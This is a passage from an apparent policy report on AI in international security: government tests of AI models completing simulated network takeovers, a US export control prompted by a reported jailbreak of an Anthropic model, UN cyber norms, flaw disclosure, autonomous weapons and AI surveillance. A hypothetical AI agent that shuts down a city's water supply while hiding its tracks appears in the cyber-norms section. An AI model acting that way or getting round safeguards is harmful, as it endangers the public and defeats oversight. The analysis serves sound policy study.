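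The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the claim independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

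The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

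These limits were shrinking by May. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten, the same score as the Mythos version that caused the alarm in April. So within weeks, any plan to contain this ability by controlling one company's model was probably too narrow.

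American officials considered much stronger controls than they adopted. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as regulators approve new medicines. In early May the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But Trump postponed an executive order planned for 21 May after technology executives objected. The version he signed on 2 June kept government review voluntary and limited it to 30 days, down from 90 in a leaked draft.

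CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. That is a fair judgement of the order, but officials had changed in other ways. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* credits Bessent with steering the administration away from a hands-off policy. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the administration had lacked interest in talks with China, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

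The response to Mythos is evidence against the idea that measuring a danger leads states to agree on it. Few dangerous abilities have clearer test results than hacking, yet American officials used the results to protect their own banks and networks and proposed no limits on American hacking.

### Who may use the strongest models?

Ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, the Commerce Department issued a compulsory order telling Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily sort users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By several accounts, this was the first American export control on particular AI models rather than chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

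According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the officials' letter gave no details of their concern. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but its claim about other models fits the test results for GPT-5.5.

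The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity to it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. The administration was worried about Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies as well as criminals, and the CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

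American officials wanted to keep a hacking tool from their enemies, but the ban also covered allies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". A German hospital that relied on Fable 5 to find flaws in its own systems would have lost access overnight. China had even less reason than the allies to see the ban as a model for shared rules, because Washington was already restricting China's access to advanced chips.

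### The voluntary UN rules

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 UN norms for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals, or impairs its services to the public. Under others, states should not let their territory be used for wrongful cyber operations, and should encourage people to report software flaws.

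The infrastructure norm restricts damage but not spying, so an intelligence agency can read a power company's email without clearly breaking the norm. The norm is also not binding. In December 2015, the same month that the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denies involvement. Even so, rivals that hack each other agreed to a written limit on their own conduct, which goes further than condemning criminals.

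The working group that ended in July 2025 reaffirmed the norms and agreed on a permanent successor, the UN Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, notes that this is the UN's first permanent body for international cyber security. The Mechanism held its first full session on 20–24 July 2026 and scheduled the first meetings of its two thematic groups for 7–11 December. One group will deal with specific threats and the other with helping countries build up their defences.

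States brought their old disagreements to the new UN Global Mechanism. The Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association. The European Union wants states to carry out the existing framework, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*. Decisions require consensus, so any government can block either course. States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

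Governments have discussed AI in these talks but have not agreed on a norm specifically about AI-driven attacks. EU Cyber Direct notes that the old working group had no mandate to address AI, although IISD reports that its members mentioned the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure. In July 2026 the EU made AI's effect on cyber security one of its priorities. The Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which could help bring the two subjects together.

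States may need an agreement on AI-driven cyberattacks because the 2015 text assumes that people decide what to attack. Suppose a government sent an AI agent to copy documents from a city's computers, and the agent shut down the water supply while trying to hide its tracks. The government could argue that it had not "intentionally" damaged anything. States could close this gap by agreeing that a government is responsible for whatever its agents do, but then the states that use such agents most would face the most blame.

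### Report the flaw or keep it?

Suppose a state's security agency uses an AI model to examine free software that runs on servers in nearly every country, and the model finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over any of those servers.

If the agency reports the flaw, the developers can write a fix. The state's own banks, hospitals and ministries become safer once they install it, and the agency may earn some trust abroad. But its rivals can install the fix too, so the agency loses a way into their computers. Publishing a fix also helps attackers for a while, because an AI model can compare the old and new versions of the software, work out the flaw and attack anyone who is slow to update.

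If the agency keeps the flaw, it can read a rival's files for months or save the flaw for a war, but its own country is exposed to anyone else who finds it. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before the method for exploiting it leaked. Microsoft had issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it two months later, when the WannaCry attack used that method and disrupted hospitals across England.

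Suppose, for illustration, that a year of secretly using a flaw is worth 10 to the state and that a rival's attack using the same flaw would do 50 in damage. Keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack within the year is below 20%, because 20% of 50 is 10. If AI raised that chance from 10% to 40%, the expected loss would rise from 5 to 20, and the agency should report the flaw instead of keeping it secret.

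AI probably makes it more likely that a rival will find the same flaw, since the rival can search the same code with a similar model. This would give every government more reason to disclose the flaws it finds, even without a treaty. But if AI finds so many flaws that two agencies rarely find the same one, governments still gain by keeping them secret. Agencies may also underestimate the harm of secrecy, because they benefit from the spying while a hospital or bank suffers the attack.

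Suppose the United States and China promised to report every serious flaw in widely used software within 30 days of finding it. Neither could check whether the other complied, because a hidden flaw is only information and leaves no sign until someone uses it. Even then, the victim cannot tell whether the attacker found it the day before or five years earlier. Each agency could report the flaws it had no use for and keep the best. Inspectors would have to read the other agency's secret files, and their own government could then use whatever they found.

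The rule would also burden the two sides unequally, because the country with the better models would probably find more flaws and have to give up more of them. The clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in June does not settle what American spies should do with flaws they find themselves.

### A narrower bargain

States might do better to agree on which targets to spare than on which tools to give up. Power grids, water systems and hospitals are obvious candidates because the 2015 norm already covers them and a violation would often be visible, even if nobody could prove who was responsible. The United States and China could promise not to use AI agents to disrupt these systems, and use the incident channel to report any agent that got into them by accident.

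Two governments that hack each other have reached a partial deal before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but the agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now believes such cyber deals put American companies at a disadvantage. American negotiators would have to overcome that skepticism to win support at home for a new deal.

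Governments would also disagree about what the promise covers. The UN working group left each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical, so a government could put almost anything on its list. Armies use the same power stations and ports as civilians, and many commanders would want to keep the option of disabling them in a war. Hackers would have to break in beforehand, and in peacetime those preparations look much like spying. In August 2025 American, Spanish and other agencies accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of targeting networks around the world to reach sensitive data and critical infrastructure. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that China opposes hacking and called the charge disinformation.

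The case for restraint is stronger for nuclear command systems, the networks that warn of attacks and carry launch orders. If Chinese officers found an American AI agent in their command systems during a crisis, they might conclude that the United States was about to disable their missiles and feel pressure to use them first. Neither government would want the other to make that mistake. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers who decides to use nuclear weapons, but not hacking into nuclear command systems. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

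Each side would still have reasons to hesitate before promising not to hack the other's nuclear command systems. Intelligence agencies may be unwilling to give up a source of warning that an enemy is preparing to launch. Some satellites and communication links carry both nuclear and conventional orders, so a promise to avoid them would also protect the other side's conventional forces. A government might have to reveal which networks were off limits, which would give its rival a list of targets. A government that reported an intrusion would also be admitting that its most sensitive systems were vulnerable.

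AI agents would make even a sincere promise harder to keep. An agent told to map a military network might follow a connection into a nuclear system without its operators noticing. To be sure of keeping its promise, a government would have to keep its agents out of any network that might connect to such a system, and it would often not know which networks those were.

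## Which limits on military AI can rival states accept?

The United States and China have accepted one written limit on military AI, which is that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. American officials say the two countries reached a broader understanding in November 2026, but China has not published one. Most other governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the leading military powers have discussed one for more than a decade without accepting a binding limit.

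### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Either government can quote the nuclear commitment back to the other, because the White House published it and the Chinese government repeated it in its own summary, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese report.

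The commitment requires only that a human make the decision to launch. If software in an American warning centre wrongly detected incoming missiles and recommended an immediate launch, the president could follow that advice and the United States would still have kept the commitment. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch in this way.

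Neither leader gave up much, since no leader wants a machine that can launch the country's missiles without permission. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership, reportedly left the final decision to launch to officers in a bunker.

Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent told CNBC that both agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. But Bessent also described a narrower limit, saying in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

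A rule that a human must take part in choosing targets would restrict armies much more than a rule that a human must launch the operation. If a general ordered an offensive and let 500 drones choose their own targets for six hours, the general would obey the second rule but break the first.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In the Xinhua report that Global Times carried, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The Chinese readout also promised more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese officials may think "human control" already covers military use, or they may not want to make a written commitment about their armed forces. Until they confirm Bessent's account, the understanding rests on his television interview,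 and he does not run the armed forces.

CBS News reported in September that the two governments have separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The memorandum could be useful even without limits on weapons, because an officer who saw a Chinese drone behave strangely could ask whether anyone had ordered it to.

### Why nuclear states voted against human control

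In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, did not. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it.

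Three of the six had already made a similar promise. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly declared that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, so they probably objected to other parts of the resolution. It covered communications systems, such as satellites and radio links, as well as the decision to launch, so a government that used AI to route messages might have to show that humans oversaw that too. The Assembly also tied its demand to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear states tend to resist pressure from others to disarm. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly endorse rules for commanding them.

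American officials said they opposed a second resolution, on military AI in general, because it risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Yet the resolution, which passed by 167 to 5, mainly called for informal exchanges between states in Geneva. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Klare considers the American vote on nuclear command consistent with the same outlook.

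The same administration later presented Bessent's understanding with China as an achievement. Trump's officials therefore seem to object less to human control than to the Assembly making rules about it, since each vote gives other states grounds to ask for reports, meetings and eventually a treaty.

India has shown that a nuclear state can publicly support human control of nuclear weapons. In October 2026 its delegate, Manish Tewari, told a UN disarmament debate that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Countries without nuclear weapons want more than statements. At a UN conference on 4 December, members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command.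 All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### The Geneva talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

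In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Tom Berendsen, foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, announced the agreement (Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts also agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

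The members then held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November, and members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The experts will also recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

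The choice of verb matters because a government that agrees to "negotiate" a treaty accepts that a treaty is the aim, even if it may later refuse to sign. If it agrees to "elaborate" an instrument, it can help write detailed rules and then insist in 2028 that they remain voluntary.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's one real result was to commit the main military powers to working on an instrument, without requiring them to give up any weapon.

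### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The table shows the main votes on autonomous weapons. The first two were in the full Assembly, and the third was in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly.

| Vote | In favour | Against | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
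| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals hardly changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. In 2024 the Assembly approved only informal consultations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In 2025 it asked the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In 2026 the committee called for negotiations on rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Votes in the same committee are the best comparison. It approved the weaker 2025 text by 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer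 Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and support grew slightly for the stronger 2026 text.

China did not vote against any of these resolutions. It abstained in the full Assembly in 2025, as it had in the committee in 2023, along with states such as Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Abstaining lets China avoid opposing a popular cause without committing its military to anything.

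In 2023 Russia's delegate argued that the General Assembly's resolution on lethal autonomous weapons was meant to undermine the expert talks in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Duplicating an existing negotiation is a reasonable concern. But Russia can block any decision in Geneva and cannot block one in the General Assembly, so it would have reason to prefer Geneva even if the talks there were going badly.

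The majority could write a treaty without the big powers. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Five of Russia's European neighbours have since left that treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly constrain its members until one felt threatened by a neighbour outside it.

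### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits on the responsible use of military AI has produced only voluntary texts, and the United States and China have become less willing to sign even those.

- **The Hague, February 2023.** About 60 countries endorsed a call to action, including both the United States and China.
- **Seoul, September 2024.** About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The United States signed, but China did not.
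- **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026.** Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China did.

The United States signed in Seoul but refused in A Coruña. By then the president had changed, and with him the government's view of international rules on AI. Each text may have been harder to sign than the one before, because the organisers moved from general aims in The Hague towards more practical guidance, but that doesn't explain the American reversal. Autonomous weapons were useful to American commanders in both years, so a state's willingness to accept a limit depends on more than whether it wants the weapon.

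### Speed

Militaries want AI partly because it can find and strike targets faster than people can. Suppose 60 drones will reach a ship in two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot. The officer can approve 12 shots before the drones arrive. A system that fires by itself might stop most of the other 48 drones, so few navies would accept a rule that a human must approve every shot.

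Jamming gives armies another reason to want autonomous drones. An enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by cutting its radio link, but a drone that recognises its target can finish the attack alone. A country that accepted a ban on autonomous drones while its enemy did not would give up a weapon that the enemy could still use.

If one side's software can respond in seconds, the other side has less time to consult anyone and more reason to automate its own response. Both might prefer to give officers time to think, but neither can safely slow down alone. American officials have resisted limits even from a supplier, Anthropic, in a dispute over using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

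### Definitions that exempt one's own weapons

China has told the Geneva talks that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition, in working papers of 2018 and 2022, makes this a much smaller concession than it seems. For China, an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five features:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it starts
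- it kills without distinguishing between targets
- it learns by itself and develops beyond what humans expect

Chinese diplomats consider even highly autonomous weapons acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

A drone might fly to an area, look for vehicles that match a stored profile, and destroy one without asking anybody, though its operator could call it back by radio. It would be an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, because it selects and attacks a target by itself. But China's ban would not cover it, because its operator can stop it and it does not attack at random, so an army could build thousands of these drones and still support the ban.

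Almost no army would want a weapon with all five features. Commanders cannot use a machine that may attack their own troops and that nobody can switch off, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. Beijing's position fits the idea that governments readily condemn weapons no one wants. It also lets Beijing look cooperative while giving up little.

Like China, the United States draws lines that suit its own weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 rules require autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but American officials decide what level is appropriate. Senior officials must review most new types, with a sensible exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks.

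The ICRC proposes a stricter test. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict the rest. The drone that hunts vehicles could remain legal if commanders limited where and for how long it searched, but it would be illegal if its stored profile were the shape of a human body. This line is clearer than China's, but it would stop armies from using such drones against infantry, which they want to do.

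### Software that inspectors cannot count

Even if governments agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, they would struggle to check whether others were obeying limits on them, because two identical drones may differ only in whether the software waits for an operator to approve an attack. An army could show inspectors its drones with the approval requirement switched on, then switch it off the day a war began.

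Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each strike, but officers could alter those records, which would also reveal how the army finds its targets. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the battlefield how far humans were involved in an attack, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish this.

A record of approval would not prove much either. Suppose an officer accepts 300 recommended targets in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The log would contain a human decision for every strike, though the officer may never have questioned the software. Bessent's understanding with China has the same problem, since a human can be "involved" without having the time or information to disagree.

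Verification may matter less for the nuclear commitment, because each leader has a selfish reason to keep control of the country's own missiles. With battlefield drones, self-interest favors giving up human control. Rivals would have to rely largely on trust where other treaties use inspectors, and the states that oppose the Assembly's resolutions have little such trust.

Governments might agree more easily to keep autonomous weapons away from non-state actors, since no large power wants gangs to have them. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people, and the UN General Assembly raised the same concern in 2024. But a group can buy ordinary drones and add software to them, so controls on military exports would catch only some cases. A state that arms a militia abroad would also dispute which groups count as unauthorised.

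### Is military AI a catastrophic risk?

The best argument for counting military AI among catastrophic risks is that it could start a war nobody intends. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An automated system that passed the warning on with high confidence, to leaders with only minutes to act, might have caused a nuclear war.

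Autonomous weapons could also cause unintended escalation at sea or on a border. If one country's unmanned boat mistook a manoeuvre for an attack and sank a patrol vessel, the other side's systems might strike back before either government knew what had happened. The Assembly's 2024 resolution mentions miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. Some researchers also warn that a small group could use very large swarms of drones to kill people on a scale that once required an army. That would depend on how cheap the drones became and how well defences worked.

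Others see military AI as ordinary arms competition. Naval mines have attacked ships without human approval for more than a century, and automatic guns that shoot down missiles have defended warships since the 1980s. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as they do to aircraft and artillery. A drone could mistake a bus for a troop carrier and kill dozens of people, which might be a war crime, but human pilots and gunners have made comparable mistakes. If the software made fewer of them, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. Campaigners themselves say that weapons able to strike independently have so far appeared only in some cases, not on a wide scale.

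Campaigners sometimes blur these two arguments. In a joint appeal before the review conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called autonomous weapons "potentially catastrophic" (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Most of the dangers they listed, such as unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and a lack of accountability, are serious but not catastrophic in this sense. These dangers are good reasons for a treaty, but they would not persuade a general who thinks the weapons will help win a war.

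AI in nuclear command and warning is a catastrophic risk because a single error could kill millions. A drone that picks out vehicles is not a catastrophic risk on its own, but it becomes part of one when nuclear-armed rivals let large numbers of such weapons respond to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. A rule for that situation might allow the drones but require a human decision before forces fire across a particular border or at another nuclear power's ships. This would slow each side's response in the places where a mistake is most dangerous, while leaving both free to use autonomous weapons elsewhere.

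## When do states treat AI surveillance as a danger, and when as a security tool?

States usually call AI surveillance a danger when a foreign government or a company uses it, and a security tool when their own police or intelligence agencies do. Rivals gain little by limiting each other's surveillance because governments mostly use it on their own populations, whereas weapons mainly threaten people abroad and so give rivals a reason to bargain. UNESCO's members, the European Union and the Council of Europe have all adopted texts against some uses of AI surveillance, but UNESCO's is voluntary and the other two allow exemptions for national security.

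### What AI adds

Governments have long collected information through cameras, wiretaps and files, but they needed people to go through it, and AI can now do much of that work. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 residents, and even more informants.

Face recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match in a collection such as identity card photographs. Voice recognition does the same with recorded speech. With face recognition, a street camera can produce a list of who walked past and when, which an officer can search years later.

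AI can also link records that reveal little on their own. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) points out that the American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he writes, can turn this scattered data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. A parking payment, a train ticket and a phone switched off for two hours might together suggest that a civil servant had met a journalist. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for checking Uyghurs' travel bookings against police records.

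Language models can read messages, too. If a million people each sent 30 messages a day and a human reader needed ten seconds for each, reading them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A keyword filter is cheaper but misses sarcasm and code words, which a language model can often understand. Models also make mistakes, and one that wrongly flagged one message in a thousand would raise 30,000 false alarms a day.

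### Could surveillance make a repressive government permanent?

Some researchers fear that AI surveillance could make a government impossible to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thought totalitarian states had softened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and partly because people could see freer countries abroad. Better technology for control and a single world government could remove both pressures. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

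The version that concerns AI rests on four premises:

- people can remove a repressive government only if they can organise before it stops them
- AI will let the government detect nearly all such organising, including among its own officials and soldiers
- the government will be able to act on what it detects
- nothing else, such as a lost war, an economic collapse or a leader's death, will bring it down

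The second premise has to include insiders because they are the people who usually remove dictators. Of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32, according to the political scientist Milan Svolik. A ruler therefore needs to watch generals more closely than student protesters, but whoever runs the surveillance system would be well placed to use it against the ruler.

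The Stasi's experience is evidence against the third premise. It knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but officials in Leipzig did not order their forces to fire on the crowds, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. A government could try to solve this by using machines in place of people who might refuse to use force, but then it would need much more than surveillance.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Leaders still die and economies still fail, and surveillance may make a government worse at anticipating trouble. People who know that the state reads their messages learn to write loyal ones, so officials might know where everyone is and still misjudge what they would do in a crisis.

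The argument gives better reason to think that AI could prolong repressive rule than that AI could make it permanent. Prolonged repression would still be a serious danger, because if surveillance kept a government in power for another 60 years, two generations might never have a chance to replace it.

### Evidence on unrest and exports

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. They combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

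Places that buy cameras differ from places that don't, which made it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. The economists used the weather to test this, since people protest more on some kinds of days than on others. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in other areas. Firms with these contracts produced about 49% more software products over the following two years and became more likely to export.

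The study is good evidence that police technology can reduce local protest, but it provides little evidence about whether a government would last. It also relies on news reports of unrest, which may be incomplete because of censorship. In November 2022, after years of police technology purchases, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's COVID restrictions. Police later used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

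In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years of unrest at home, but showed no such preference for American AI. Their institutions also tended to weaken around the time of the purchases. This does not prove that the technology caused the decline, because a government that already planned to crack down would have reason to buy it.

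In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance still depends heavily on party organisation and on informants, who may number more than ten million. If he is right, a government that bought Chinese cameras without building a similar organisation would get much less from them.

### The official case

China's leaders see surveillance as a way to prevent crime and unrest. Xi Jinping's doctrine of "comprehensive national security", introduced in 2014, names the people's safety as its aim and political security, including the Party's hold on power, as its foundation. In 2015 nine government agencies set a goal of covering key public areas with networked cameras by 2020. The same cameras can find a lost child or someone travelling to Beijing to complain about a local official, so police can defend the network without mentioning politics.

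The government has used the same reasoning in Xinjiang, where it describes its policing of Uyghurs and other Muslims as counter-terrorism. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police there used and found that it flagged lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or rarely socialising with neighbours. A system that flags so much lawful behaviour will produce many false alarms, but a government that can detain people without a fair trial faces few consequences for them.

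Chinese regulators restrict surveillance by organisations outside the state. Rules in force since June 2025 forbid face recognition devices in hotel rooms and public toilets, and organisations that hold face data on at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. In other public places, the rules allow the devices when public security requires them.

Police in democracies also argue that the technology catches dangerous people. In March 2020 India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that police had used face recognition software to identify more than 1,000 people after riots in Delhi. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition and made 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. Other software can perform much worse. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory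 tested a system that police use to search stored photographs, it found that at one setting the false-match rate was 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people.

Counter-terrorism officials have not always been able to show that surveillance produces results. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. A federal oversight board then looked into the programme and found no threat to the United States where it had made a concrete difference to an investigation. But the board could publish its findings, and Congress then ended the bulk collection.

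Such checks matter more than whether a country calls itself a democracy, and a parliament can weaken them. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed Pride marches to be banned and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Around 100,000 or more people marched in Budapest that June. Surveillance did not deter them, though it might have if they had faced prison rather than a fine.

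Governments are more alarmed by AI surveillance when other states use it. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, because of their role in Xinjiang. Chinese officials condemn American spying, and Minister of State Security Chen Yixin listed espionage among six AI risks.

### What three texts forbid and exempt

The broadest text comes from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". All 193 members adopted it, including China and Russia. The United States was not a member at the time. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some members were already known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

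Those governments gave up very little, because the Recommendation is voluntary and does not define mass surveillance. It also allows limits on human rights that have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A government with cameras on every corner could therefore argue that it uses them only to find criminals. UNESCO asked members that buy AI for law enforcement to have independent bodies monitor its effects, which would be a useful check if they did it.

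UNESCO also avoided accusing anyone, which made its text easier to adopt. Gabriela Ramos, its lead spokeswoman for the guidelines, called such technologies invasive without naming a country or company, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*.

At the time, the campaign group behind AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* complained that the European Commission's draft AI Act lacked similar language. The final Act, adopted in 2024, is narrower than UNESCO's sentence but much more precise. It generally forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Police may use it only to:

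- search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
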